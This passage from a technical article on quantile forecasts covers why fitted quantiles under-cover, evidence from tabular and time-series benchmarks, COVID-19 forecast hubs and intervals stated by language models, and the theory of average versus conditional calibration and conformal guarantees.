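| 0.05 | 78.5% | 88.0% | 92.8% | 76.0% |
| 0.1 | 77.0% | 86.0% | 90.5% | 72.0% |
| 0.2 | 74.0% | 82.0% | 86.0% | 64.0% |

The proof assumes that the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, that the inputs are normally distributed, and that the noise has a smooth distribution and is independent of the inputs. Beyond that, the shape of the noise doesn't affect the formula. The result describes the limit in which $d$ and $n$ both grow large while their ratio stays fixed and small. Older theory keeps the number of inputs fixed as the data grows, so the ratio shrinks to zero and coverage approaches τ. The two results agree when the ratio is close to zero, but the older one is of little use with 50 inputs and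 500 cases.

The shortfall arises because a fitted line is too high for some inputs and too low for others. Even if these errors average to zero, the low forecasts lose more coverage than the high ones gain. In the demand example, suppose the forecast of the 0.9 quantile is 10 units too high on half of the days, at 135.6, and 10 units too low on the other half, at 115.6. Demand stays below 135.6 on 96% of days and below 115.6 on 78%, which averages to 87% instead of 90%. The bell curve falls above its centre, so more outcomes lie within 10 units below the 0.9 quantile than within 10 units above it.

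At the median, the same errors do cancel. Forecasts of 110 and 90 cover 69% and 31% of days, which averages to exactly 50%. This matches the formula, in which the shortfall is zero at τ = 0.5 and grows further into the tail.

The shortfall in coverage grows with the square of the error. Halving the errors in the example to 5 units cuts the shortfall from 2.7 points to 0.7. For a linear fit, the sum of the squared coefficient errors is roughly proportional to $d/n$, so the shortfall is too.

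Errors in the intercept, by contrast, move every forecast in the same direction. Bai and colleagues found that the fitted intercept tends to be too low when the noise is normal but can be too high for other distributions. In the setting of their theorem, errors in the other coefficients always outweigh the intercept error. They also showed that small errors in those coefficients reduce coverage under looser conditions, including when the spread of the noise changes with the inputs. That result requires a level above 0.75, inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, and symmetric noise with a single peak.

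The formula is also a weighted average of τ and one half, with a weight of $d/n$ on the half. It becomes less accurate as $d/n$ grows, but coverage does move toward one half. When there are far more inputs than training cases, the model can match every training outcome exactly, and the choice of τ no longer affects the fit. Bai and colleagues proved that for symmetric noise such a model covers about half of new outcomes, whether its developer chose the 0.8 or the 0.99 quantile.

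Their simulations with 100 inputs agreed closely with the exact version of the theory. The short formula worked for nearly all ratios of inputs to cases up to 0.5 at the 0.8 quantile, but only for small ratios at the 0.9 and 0.95 quantiles. It also fits the simulation by Gibbs and colleagues well. With 90 inputs and 300 cases, the formula gives a coverage of 78%, so 22% of outcomes should exceed the forecast.

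### Tests on real data

Bai and colleagues also fitted the 0.9 quantile on six real datasets, using 80% of each for training and measuring coverage on the rest. The datasets concern crime rates in communities, bicycle rentals, school achievement in Tennessee, and medical spending in three survey panels. The table gives the average coverage over eight runs for a linear model and three neural networks.

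| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs | Linear | Narrow network | Wide network | Wide network, only last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1,599 | 100 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
| Bicycles | 8,708 | 18 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Schools | 1,728 | 39 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Medical, panel 19 | 12,628 | 139 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| Medical, panel 20 | 14,032 | 139 | 90.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% | 89.6% |
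| Medical, panel 21 | 12,524 | 139 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 89.2% |

The linear model's coverage is close to 90% on all six datasets, because each has many cases per input variable. The crime data have the fewest, about 16, and there the linear model falls short by a little over one percentage point. The wide network does far worse on the same data, where more than a third of new outcomes exceed a value that only one in ten should exceed. The same network stays near 90% if only its last layer is trained, so the shortfall depends on how much of the network is trained, not on its width alone.

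Some of the linear model's shortfall could also have arisen because the true relationship was not linear. To check this, Bai and colleagues reduced the training data for one medical panel and fitted the model to both the real outcomes and artificial ones generated from a linear model. With ten or fewer cases per input, the fitted quantile under-covered by about the same amount for both.

Those networks are now five years old. In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 81 datasets, with at most 5,000 training cases each. They trained a neural network called RealMLP and a boosted-tree model called XGBoost on the pinball loss at 199 quantile levels, using separate validation data to decide when to stop training. They also tested seven tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that take a whole training table as input and forecast new rows without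 refitting.

The foundation models' 90% intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes on average. RealMLP's covered too few, and XGBoost's covered far too few despite being the widest. Zhao and colleagues also measured the largest gap between stated and observed coverage at any quantile level. On the median dataset, this gap was 4 to 5 percentage points for the foundation models, 9 for RealMLP and 35 for XGBoost. Tuning for each dataset reduced it to 8 points for RealMLP and 19 for XGBoost. Chance explains part of the smaller gaps, since even perfect quantiles would have a largest gap of about four points on a test set of 400 outcomes.

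With standard settings, XGBoost's point forecasts explained only 57% of the variation in outcomes on the median dataset, compared with 82% or more for RealMLP and the foundation models. Its intervals were wide and in the wrong place, so simple overfitting probably doesn't explain its result. A wide interval is therefore not necessarily more reliable than a narrow one. The foundation models' advantage may come from pretraining on many tables, which can lead a model to widen its intervals when data are scarce, as it can with time series.

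Across the 81 datasets, coverage errors were most strongly associated with having few training cases or few cases per input. Cases per input is the inverse of the ratio in Bai and colleagues' formula. The association overstates the effect because Zhao and colleagues split each dataset in half, so small datasets also had small test sets, where chance errors are larger. They found that the accuracy of the best single forecast was a poor guide to coverage and advise measuring coverage directly.

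### A model of the wrong shape and a process that changes

If the true 0.9 quantile is curved, a fitted straight line will be too low over part of the range and too high over the rest, however much data there is. If the model has an intercept and is fitted to a long record, about 90% of new outcomes will still fall below the line overall, but only while the mix of cases stays the same. Suppose half the days in the training data are mild and half are hot, and demand falls below the line on 97% of mild days and 83% of hot ones, which averages to 90%. In a summer when four days in five are hot, the average drops to 86%, even though demand follows the same pattern as before on each type of day.

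Coverage can also fall because demand changes after the model is fitted, even if the original fit was perfect. If average demand rises from 100 to 110 units and the forecaster keeps the old quantiles, the interval from 74.4 to 125.6 covers 75% of days instead of 80%. If the average stays at 100 but the standard deviation rises from 20 to 30, the same interval covers 61%.

A change can also make intervals too wide. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated series containing a sudden break and found that the 80% intervals of classical methods covered between 97% and nearly 100% of outcomes, because the break had inflated the methods' estimates of the series' variability. TimesFM-3, Google's foundation model, covered 83% to 89% with intervals about half as wide. Its coverage averaged close to 80% across all nine simulated processes. Adler and colleagues also found that some foundation models' average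 coverage was close to the stated level.

Coverage can fall as a forecast looks further ahead, because conditions have more time to change. *TinyCast* (2026) presents a small forecasting model whose 80% intervals covered 83% of outcomes at short horizons, 67% at medium ones and 60% at long ones, or 68% overall. These figures don't show how much of the decline comes from changing conditions and how much from the model widening its intervals too slowly.

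### Forecasts of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic provided an unusually large public test of quantile forecasts under changing conditions. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams. Each forecast was a set of quantiles, such as the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles that form a 95% interval. The teams used many methods, from simulations of infection to machine learning, so the results concern quantile forecasts in general, not only those fitted by pinball loss.

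*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of reported cases, made one to four weeks ahead. Only one team's 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at the national, state and county levels, and that team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. The lowest coverage was 23%. The 50% intervals were also too narrow, covering at most 36% of outcomes for any team.

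Coverage was worst when cases were rising quickly, falling below 50% for the 95% intervals during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The Hub's ensemble, which took the median of all teams' forecasts at each quantile level, was generally among the most reliable, but in November 2020 its coverage was below 50% even one week ahead. Teams usually forecast too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. The repeated failures led the CDC to stop posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most locations at every horizon.

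Misses that happen together are harder to plan for than the same number spread out. A state official might accept a 95% interval that fails in one week out of twenty. But if the intervals fail in most states at once, at the start of a wave, the official can draw on little spare capacity elsewhere.

The Hub also ran a simple baseline, which forecast that weekly cases over the next month would equal last week's and set its spread from the size of past changes. Lopez and colleagues found that it outperformed most teams while cases were rising or falling, even though it always forecast a flat line, but only because its intervals were wider. Most teams therefore had, or at least tried to get, better information than the baseline about where cases might go, but lost the benefit by making their intervals too narrow.

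Forecasts of deaths did better than forecasts of cases, probably because reported cases give some warning of deaths, while few data give early warning of cases. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks. The ensemble's 95% intervals covered 90% of outcomes, and its 50% intervals covered 53%. Only three of the 28 models reached 90% coverage with their 95% intervals, and the lowest coverage was 31%. The ensemble's 95% intervals still covered less than 80% of outcomes during waves in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan they covered 95% or more, but they were very wide.

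Coverage figures for surges alone can mislead, because weeks chosen afterwards for being surprising will be weeks that forecasts missed. Cramer and colleagues add that scoring only the turning points would favour a forecaster who predicts a dramatic turn every week. But selecting weeks this way can't explain the low coverage of case forecasts, since most teams' coverage was also well below the stated level over the whole period.

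Influenza forecasts showed a milder version of the same pattern. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals for hospital admissions covered 90% of outcomes one week ahead and 84% four weeks ahead in the first season, and 86% and 78% in the second. Coverage again declined when admissions were changing rapidly.

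Better coverage on epidemic data seems possible. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* describes a later method whose intervals roughly matched their stated coverage on the Hub's US COVID-19 data, though those labelled 80% or higher contained slightly too few outcomes. The method's developers used only figures available on each forecast date, but they designed it after the waves had happened, an advantage the Hub's teams did not have.

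### Intervals stated by language models

A large language model can also give a 90% interval if a user asks for one, but it writes the two ends as text instead of calculating them by quantile regression on past outcomes. Its training method therefore gives no reason to expect 90% coverage, and the only way to measure the actual coverage is to count how often outcomes fall inside its intervals.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often 90% intervals from eleven language models contained the correct answer. Its 1,000 questions were about numbers in the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver supply deficit. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search a fixed archive of about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving an interval. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1%,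 followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%.

Coverage depended heavily on the size of the answer. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several models' intervals contained less than half of those larger answers. In a separate comparison of three models at stated levels of 80%, 90% and 95%, the intervals widened as the level rose, but too little, so coverage fell further below the stated level. Asking for a specific level still helped. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75% when the prompt specified 90% and 68% when it named no level.

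In an earlier test of smaller models, the stated level made hardly any difference. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models had to answer with a power of ten. On average, intervals labelled 99% contained the right answer about 65% of the time.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model answers as if it were using only part of its probability distribution, and then takes 90% or 99% of that part. If that part always holds 65% of the probability, a 90% interval covers 0.90 × 65%, or about 59%, and even a 100% interval covers at most 65%. The table compares this calculation with the results for GPT-4o-mini. It also includes intervals that the researchers built from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer, without asking it for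 a range.

| Stated coverage | Interval the model wrote | Calculation with a 65% slice | Interval built from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

The slice calculation comes close, but three numbers from one model are weak support for it. The intervals built from probabilities are a stronger clue. They cover far more answers than the intervals the model wrote, so a large part of the overconfidence arises when the model turns what it has learned into a stated range.

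Telling a model to widen its intervals would not necessarily fix low coverage, because extra width helps only if it extends towards the values that occur. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide intervals and still covered only 68% of answers. *Predictive Credit* (2026) reports that 80% intervals covered between 46% and 54% of results in forecasts of experiments on public machine-learning datasets. Giving the forecaster a full information card instead of a description widened the intervals by 21%, with no detectable gain in coverage.

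Newer models in the QuantSightBench test generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company, so its figures may understate the coverage of the latest models. The improvement may not carry over to other tasks. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test published three months later, twelve language models analysed data to estimate causal effects, and their 95% intervals contained the true effect only 39% of the time.

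## Average coverage and coverage in the case at hand

Forecasters measure coverage over many cases, but a person who acts on a forecast usually faces only one. A model's intervals can contain exactly 80% of outcomes overall even if its interval for tomorrow is far too narrow.

Suppose demand averages 100 units every day, but half of all days are calm, with a standard deviation of 10 units, and half are stormy, with a standard deviation of 30. A forecaster gives the same interval every day, 100 units plus or minus 25.8. It contains demand on 99% of calm days and 61% of stormy ones, which averages to 80%. That average is of little use to a shop manager who knows when a storm is coming. If she stocks 125.8 units every day, she will run out on about one day in ten overall, but on about one stormy day in five and one calm day in two hundred.

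A forecaster who uses the weather report can give ±12.8 units on calm days and ±38.4 on stormy ones, covering 80% of outcomes on each kind of day. These intervals average 51.3 units wide, compared with 51.6 for the constant interval. A user who checks only overall coverage and average width would see practically no difference between the two forecasters.

A worse forecast can even score better on those checks. For example, a forecaster who adjusts too little for the weather might give ±17.3 on calm days and ±30 on stormy ones. Overall coverage is still 80%, and the intervals are narrower on average than the correct ones.

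| Forecaster | Coverage on calm days | Coverage on stormy days | Average width | Pinball loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (±25.8) | 99% | 61% | 51.6 | 4.21 |
| Timid (±17.3 or ±30) | 92% | 68% | 47.3 | 3.70 |
| Correct (±12.8 or ±38.4) | 80% | 80% | 51.3 | 3.51 |

The pinball loss, unlike the average width, ranks the correct forecaster first.

Intervals with the right coverage on each kind of day also keep their overall coverage if the mix of days changes. In a season when four days in five are stormy, the correct intervals still cover 80% of days, while the constant interval covers only 69%.

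### Three kinds of calibration, in order of strength

"The 0.9 quantile is calibrated" can mean at least three things. For a forecast $\hat q_\tau(x)$ calculated from inputs $x$, they are:

- **Average calibration:** the outcome is at or below the forecast with probability τ over all cases, $P(Y \le \hat q_\tau(X)) = \tau$.
- **Quantile-conditioned calibration:** the same holds among the cases with any given forecast value $v$, $P(Y \le \hat q_\tau(X) \mid \hat q_\tau(X) = v) = \tau$.
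- **Conditional calibration:** the same holds among the cases with any given inputs, $P(Y \le \hat q_\tau(x) \mid X = x) = \tau$.

Of the three kinds of calibration, conditional calibration is the strongest and average calibration is the weakest. The forecast depends only on the inputs, so the cases that share a forecast value are a mixture of cases with various inputs. If coverage is τ for each set of inputs, it is also τ at each forecast value. If coverage is τ at each forecast value, it is τ overall.

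The converse fails at both steps. The timid forecaster's 0.9 quantile is calibrated on average, but demand stays at or below the forecast on 96% of the days when the forecast is 117.3 and on 84% of the days when it is 130. The constant forecaster passes the quantile-conditioned test because it always forecasts the same value, but it fails when the days are split by weather. A user can therefore find the timid forecaster's fault from a record of forecasts and outcomes, but also needs to know the weather to find the constant forecaster's fault.

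Conditional calibration always depends on a choice of inputs. The correct intervals in the example are calibrated given the weather, but could still be too narrow on stormy Saturdays.

Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, prove a longer version of this ordering. It includes auto-calibration, which requires that, among cases with the same forecast distribution, outcomes behave like random draws from that distribution. This is stronger than quantile-conditioned calibration, since two days can have the same forecast 0.9 quantile but different forecast distributions. They deliberately leave inputs out of their framework, on the principle that forecasts should be judged only against outcomes, but they note that other information becomes critical in questions such as fairness.

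Bröcker (2022), in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, calls systems with only average calibration "generally inadequate for decision support". His definition of calibration for one-step forecasts requires coverage of τ given all earlier forecasts and outcomes. If demand exceeds the forecast 0.9 quantile on ten days in a row and then stays below it for ninety, average coverage is 90%, but someone who watched the run of misses would have had good reason to expect another.

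### Sharpness

Two calibrated forecasts can differ greatly in usefulness, so forecasters also look at sharpness, which is how narrow the forecast spread is. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposed the now standard aim of "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration", under which a narrower interval is better only if its stated coverage is right.

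They illustrated the need for both criteria with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, around a centre that itself varied from one outcome to the next, also with a standard deviation of 1. Four forecasters competed:

- The ideal forecaster knew the centre and gave the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignored the centre and always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes.
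- The unfocused forecaster mixed the true distribution with a copy of it, shifted up or down at random by one unit.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised it, passed each task at random to one of three students. One student always aimed half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one gave a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

The last column of the table is the continuous ranked probability score, which equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels.

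| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

All four look calibrated, although every one of Hamill's forecasts is wrong. The students' errors nearly cancel, so average coverage is within about a third of a percentage point of the stated level at every quantile.

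The climatological forecaster has the right coverage because, by definition, 90% of all outcomes lie at or below the 0.9 quantile of all outcomes. A weather service could therefore use past Julys to set one temperature range, give it every day of July, and be right at the stated rate as long as the climate stayed stable. But the range would not change when a heatwave was likely the next day.

Comparing average widths helps identify the climatological forecaster here because the input it ignores determines the centre of the distribution. In the demand example, the weather changes only the spread, so the average width barely helps identify a forecaster that ignores it. Gneiting and colleagues proved that if a forecaster gives the same distribution every time and is calibrated on average, the variance of that distribution is at least the average variance of the true distributions. The two are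 equal only if the true mean never changes. Mean demand is 100 on calm and stormy days alike, so ignoring the weather doesn't raise the forecast's variance above that average. When widths vary from case to case, Gneiting and colleagues recommend plotting all of them instead of reporting only the average.

They also constructed forecasts that, like the timid forecaster's, are calibrated on average but have less spread than the true distribution. Choosing the sharpest forecast with correct average coverage can therefore mean choosing the wrong one. They conjectured that the sharpest forecast is the ideal one if the calibration requirement is strong enough.

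The word "marginal" has two meanings in this literature. Papers on conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals using errors on held-out data, call average coverage "marginal coverage". Gneiting and colleagues use "marginal calibration" to mean that the average of the forecast distributions matches the distribution of outcomes.

### Cancelling errors in time series foundation models

Average coverage also hides errors in time series foundation models. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tests 14 of these models on 55 dataset configurations from energy, traffic, weather, finance, health, sales and cloud computing. It compares stated and observed coverage at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

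Each forecast covers many future steps, such as the next 48 hours. Let $p_h(\tau)$ be the observed coverage of the τ quantile at step $h$, out of $H$ steps. The pooled error, which Adler and colleagues had used in earlier work, averages coverage over all steps before comparing it with τ. The step-wise error makes the comparison at each step and then averages:

$$E_{\text{pooled}} = \Big|\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} p_h(\tau) - \tau\Big|, \qquad E_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} \big|p_h(\tau) - \tau\big|.$$

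The pooled error and the step-wise error are both averages over the nine quantile levels. If the 0.9 quantile covers 95% of outcomes at one step and 85% at the next, the pooled error at that level is zero and the step-wise error is five percentage points.

The value-wise error goes further and compares coverage with τ among forecasts of similar value at each step, so it measures failures of quantile-conditioned calibration. The worst-step error is the largest value-wise error at any step. The measures always satisfy

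$$E_{\text{pooled}} \le E_{\text{step}} \le E_{\text{value}} \le E_{\text{worst}},$$

because each of the first two inequalities takes absolute values before an average that previously let positive and negative errors cancel. A maximum is never below an average, which gives the last. The table shows seven of the models, with errors in percentage points averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Pooled | Step-wise | Value-wise | Worst step |
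|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 19.1 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 18.0 |
| TabPFN-TS | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 18.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 21.6 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 26.3 |

The step-wise error exceeded the pooled error in 98% of the combinations of model and dataset, by 40% on average. The rankings also changed, with TabPFN-TS ninth of the fourteen models on pooled error and second on value-wise error, although the differences between most models are small. Most of Sundial's error was visible even in its average coverage, since its 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes.

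Some of the additional value-wise error is noise, because coverage in a small group of forecasts differs from the stated level by chance. The researchers estimated this noise by shuffling the records of hits and misses between series, which breaks any link between coverage and forecast value. After this correction, the gap between step-wise and value-wise error shrank from 3.7 to 1.7 points for TiRex and from 4.5 to 2.5 for Moirai-Large. It remained statistically significant in 65% of the combinations that allowed a test, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The gap between pooled and step-wise error was significant in 82%.

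The value-wise estimate of error can also be too low, because it fits a curve on which coverage never falls as the forecast value rises. Where coverage does fall, the fit averages it out. The timid forecaster's quantiles have lower coverage at higher forecast values, so their estimated error would be zero even with unlimited data.

Two cases show how the errors cancel. Moirai-Small forecast hourly air pollution with a pooled error of only 1.5 points. But when it predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile, and when it predicted low pollution, 2% did. If a city issued warnings based on the lower quantile, its false alarm rate would be far higher than the stated 10%. Chronos-T5-Small forecast traffic speeds in Seattle at five-minute intervals. When it predicted congestion, 29% of actual speeds were above its 0.9 quantile, compared with 4% when it predicted fast traffic.

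In both cases the extreme forecasts were too extreme. The same pattern appeared for other models on electricity data and on series from a forecasting competition. The researchers picked these examples because the pooled error was small while the value-wise error was significant, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often it does.

Coverage errors can also cancel across the hours of the day. Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly Seattle traffic had a pooled error of only 0.8 points, but their step-wise error was 9.8 points, and coverage at some hours was off by as much as 38 points. A planner interested only in tomorrow's rush hour would face the full error for that hour, because errors at other hours would not offset it.

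Pooling hides more error in longer forecasts. Across 21 dataset configurations, the pooled error rose from 5.6 points for forecasts of about 49 steps to 9.7 points for forecasts of about 737 steps. The step-wise error rose from 7.3 to 14.4 points, so the gap between the two measures nearly tripled, from 1.7 to 4.7 points.

A few datasets distort these figures because many of their outcomes are identical. At night, for example, solar power is zero, and so is every quantile of a perfect forecast. All outcomes are then at or below the 0.1 quantile, so its coverage is 100%. Leaving out these datasets reduced the average gap between step-wise and value-wise error only from 3.5 to 3.3 points.

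### Why one relabelling cannot repair every forecast

A simple way to correct a pretrained model is to relabel its quantiles. If past outcomes fell at or below the model's 0.95 quantile only 90% of the time, a user can treat that quantile as the 0.9 quantile. In general, the user estimates an increasing function $g$ from past forecasts and replaces the model's τ quantile with its $g(\tau)$ quantile. The user applies the same function to every forecast at every step.

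*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that some such function removes the pooled error completely if pooled coverage changes smoothly with the level. But the step-wise error can never fall below half the original gap between step-wise and pooled error.

The proof is easiest to follow with two steps, where the 0.9 quantile covers 95% of outcomes at one step and 85% at the other. Relabelling to a higher level raises both forecasts, so the first step still has coverage of 95% or more. Relabelling to a lower level lowers both, so the second still has coverage of 85% or less. Either way, one step has an error of at least five points, so the average error over both is at least 2.5 points. The original gap was five points, because the pooled error was zero. With more steps, the same argument applies to the total over-coverage and total under-coverage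 at each level, since relabelling can reduce only one of them.

The timid forecaster has the same problem with weather. Any relabelling that widens the intervals for stormy weather also widens those for calm weather, which are already too wide.

Correcting the average can even make quantile-conditioned calibration worse. The proof uses two kinds of case for which a model predicts the same median. Grouping forecasts by value puts both kinds together, which hides a large error in each. To correct the pooled coverage, the user has to relabel another quantile level as the median, and at that level the two forecasts differ. The relabelled median then covers every outcome of one kind and none of the other, so the quantile-conditioned error rises to 50 percentage points. This is an artificial worst case, and the experiments found nothing like it.

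The researchers tried four relabelling methods on the 42 dataset configurations with at least 50 forecast windows. They fitted each method to the earliest 20% of the windows where a series had more than one, and tested it on the rest. The results were similar, since all four estimate much the same curve. The most direct method, isotonic recalibration, uses the observed coverage at each level as the new label. It changed the errors as follows:

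| Measure | Average change |
|---|---|
| Pooled error | −37% |
| Step-wise error | −19% |
| Value-wise error | −15% |
| Gap between step-wise and pooled error | +24% |

Relabelling helped the models with the largest overall errors most. It reduced pooled error by 51% to 62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, and by 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. For daily Seattle traffic, it raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. But it barely changed the cancelling errors in the pollution and five-minute traffic forecasts, and for hourly traffic it increased the step-wise error on later data from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

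Part of the remaining pooled error came from changes over time. When the researchers drew the fitting windows at random from the whole period, the pooled error fell by 67% instead of 37%. A user who has only past data should expect the smaller reduction.

Relabelling is also risky beyond the levels used to fit it. In a test with four models, isotonic recalibration fitted only to levels from 0.1 to 0.9 did not improve the labels of the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve, roughly halved the errors in those labels.

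To remove the errors that cancel each other out, a correction would have to depend on the forecast step, the forecast value or other inputs. Statisticians have largely settled how much such a correction can achieve without further assumptions.

### The limits of conditional guarantees

Ideally, a method would guarantee 80% coverage for every set of inputs, using a limited record and no assumptions about how the data arise. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why this cannot be achieved. In their example, a doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. The ranges could have 95% average coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage for older patients is high enough to compensate.

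Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that when inputs vary continuously, as temperature does, a method that guarantees coverage for every individual set of inputs, without assumptions about the data's distribution, must give intervals of infinite expected length. No past day had exactly tomorrow's temperature, so the data cannot rule out that demand behaves differently at that temperature. The guarantee has to hold even if it does, so the interval must allow for almost any level of demand.

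Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help. Suppose a method must cover 95% of outcomes in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however oddly the group is defined. An easy but wasteful solution is to give intervals with 99.5% average coverage. Even if all the misses fall in one group of that size, the group's miss rate is 0.5% divided by 10%, or 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can give meaningfully shorter intervals on average.

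Getting 80% coverage in every such group requires 98% coverage on average, by the same calculation. With a normal distribution, the interval becomes about 80% wider, going from ±1.28 to ±2.33 standard deviations. It widens even more for smaller groups and for distributions with heavier tails.

The impossibility of useful guarantees for individual inputs still stands, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives it by a different route. But the result concerns guarantees that hold for every possible distribution, so conditional coverage need not be poor in practice. If similar inputs lead to similar outcomes, a good model can approach the right coverage as data accumulate. According to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), practical methods therefore guarantee average coverage and aim for conditional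 coverage approximately, or in the limit of large samples.

A user can also look for failures of conditional coverage. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that it fails exactly when someone can use the inputs to predict hits and misses better than by always quoting the stated coverage. The constant interval in the demand example fails this test, because anyone who knows the weather can predict a 99% chance of a hit on calm days and 61% on stormy ones. Finding no such predictor doesn't prove that conditional coverage holds, because one might still exist.

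### Coverage for chosen groups

In the demand example, weather takes only two values and each occurs on hundreds of past days, so the impossibility result for individual inputs does not apply to it. More generally, a forecaster can guarantee coverage within groups chosen in advance, such as stormy days or patients under 25.

If the groups do not overlap, the forecaster can treat each one separately, for example by setting the interval for stormy days from past errors on stormy days. Overlapping groups are harder because one case, such as a stormy Saturday, can belong to several. Barber and colleagues calculate the width that each group requires and use the largest width among the groups a case belongs to. This is safe but can make the intervals much too wide.

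Candès later helped to develop a more exact method. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, begin by rewriting conditional coverage as a list of averages. An 80% interval $C(X)$ has exact conditional coverage if

$$E\big[f(X)\,(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - 0.8)\big] = 0$$

for every function $f$ of the inputs. This is impossible to guarantee for all functions, but the forecaster can choose a shorter list. With only the constant function $f = 1$, the condition is average coverage. Adding a function that equals one on stormy days and zero otherwise requires 80% coverage on stormy days, and another function does the same for Saturdays.

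The method fits a quantile regression to past forecast errors, with one input for each group. An ordinary fit of this kind can cover too few new outcomes, for the same reason as any quantile regression with many inputs. Gibbs and colleagues correct for this by including the new case in the fit and testing which outcomes would be compatible with it. For any finite list of groups $\mathcal{G}$ and $n$ past cases, coverage in each group $G$ is then at least the stated level, and exceeds it by at most

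$$\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)},$$

where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups. With 1,000 past days and two groups of equal size, coverage at a stated level of 80% lies between 80% and 80.4%. With ten groups, one that contains a tenth of the days could have coverage of up to 90%. A version with a random element makes the coverage exact.

A longer list of groups requires more data. Barber and colleagues showed that if the groups are varied enough to single out almost any combination of past cases, the guarantee again requires the wasteful intervals. If the groups are simple and each contains many cases, the intervals can be close to the best of their type. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups that depend partly on the outcome and to cases that only partly belong to a group.

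These guarantees still concern averages. Coverage can be 80% on stormy days but poor on stormy Saturdays, unless the forecaster treats those Saturdays as a separate group. The guarantees also assume that past and future cases come from the same process. Coverage within each group still holds if storms become more or less frequent, but not if customers change how they behave during storms.

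## Comparing errors at the median with errors at other quantiles

Coverage shows whether a forecast's quantile levels are right, but not which of two forecasters is more useful. To rank forecasters, people usually compare average errors, often with one figure for the median and others for the remaining quantiles. These figures are easy to misread because a gap between two of them can come from the error measure rather than forecast quality.

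### The 0.9 quantile as a point forecast

In the demand example, the median forecast of 100 misses demand by 16.0 units on average, and the 0.9 quantile forecast of 125.6 misses by 27.5. Both forecasts equal the true quantiles, so the larger error does not mean that the model is worse at high quantiles than at the median. No better model could close the gap.

Average absolute error is lowest at the median for any distribution, so other quantiles should be expected to do worse on this measure. The 0.9 quantile should lie above demand on nine days in ten, but its full distance from demand on each of those days counts as error.

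A wrong 0.9 quantile can also have a lower absolute error than the right one. The table also includes 112.8, the 0.9 quantile given by the narrow forecaster, who assumed a standard deviation of 10 units instead of 20.

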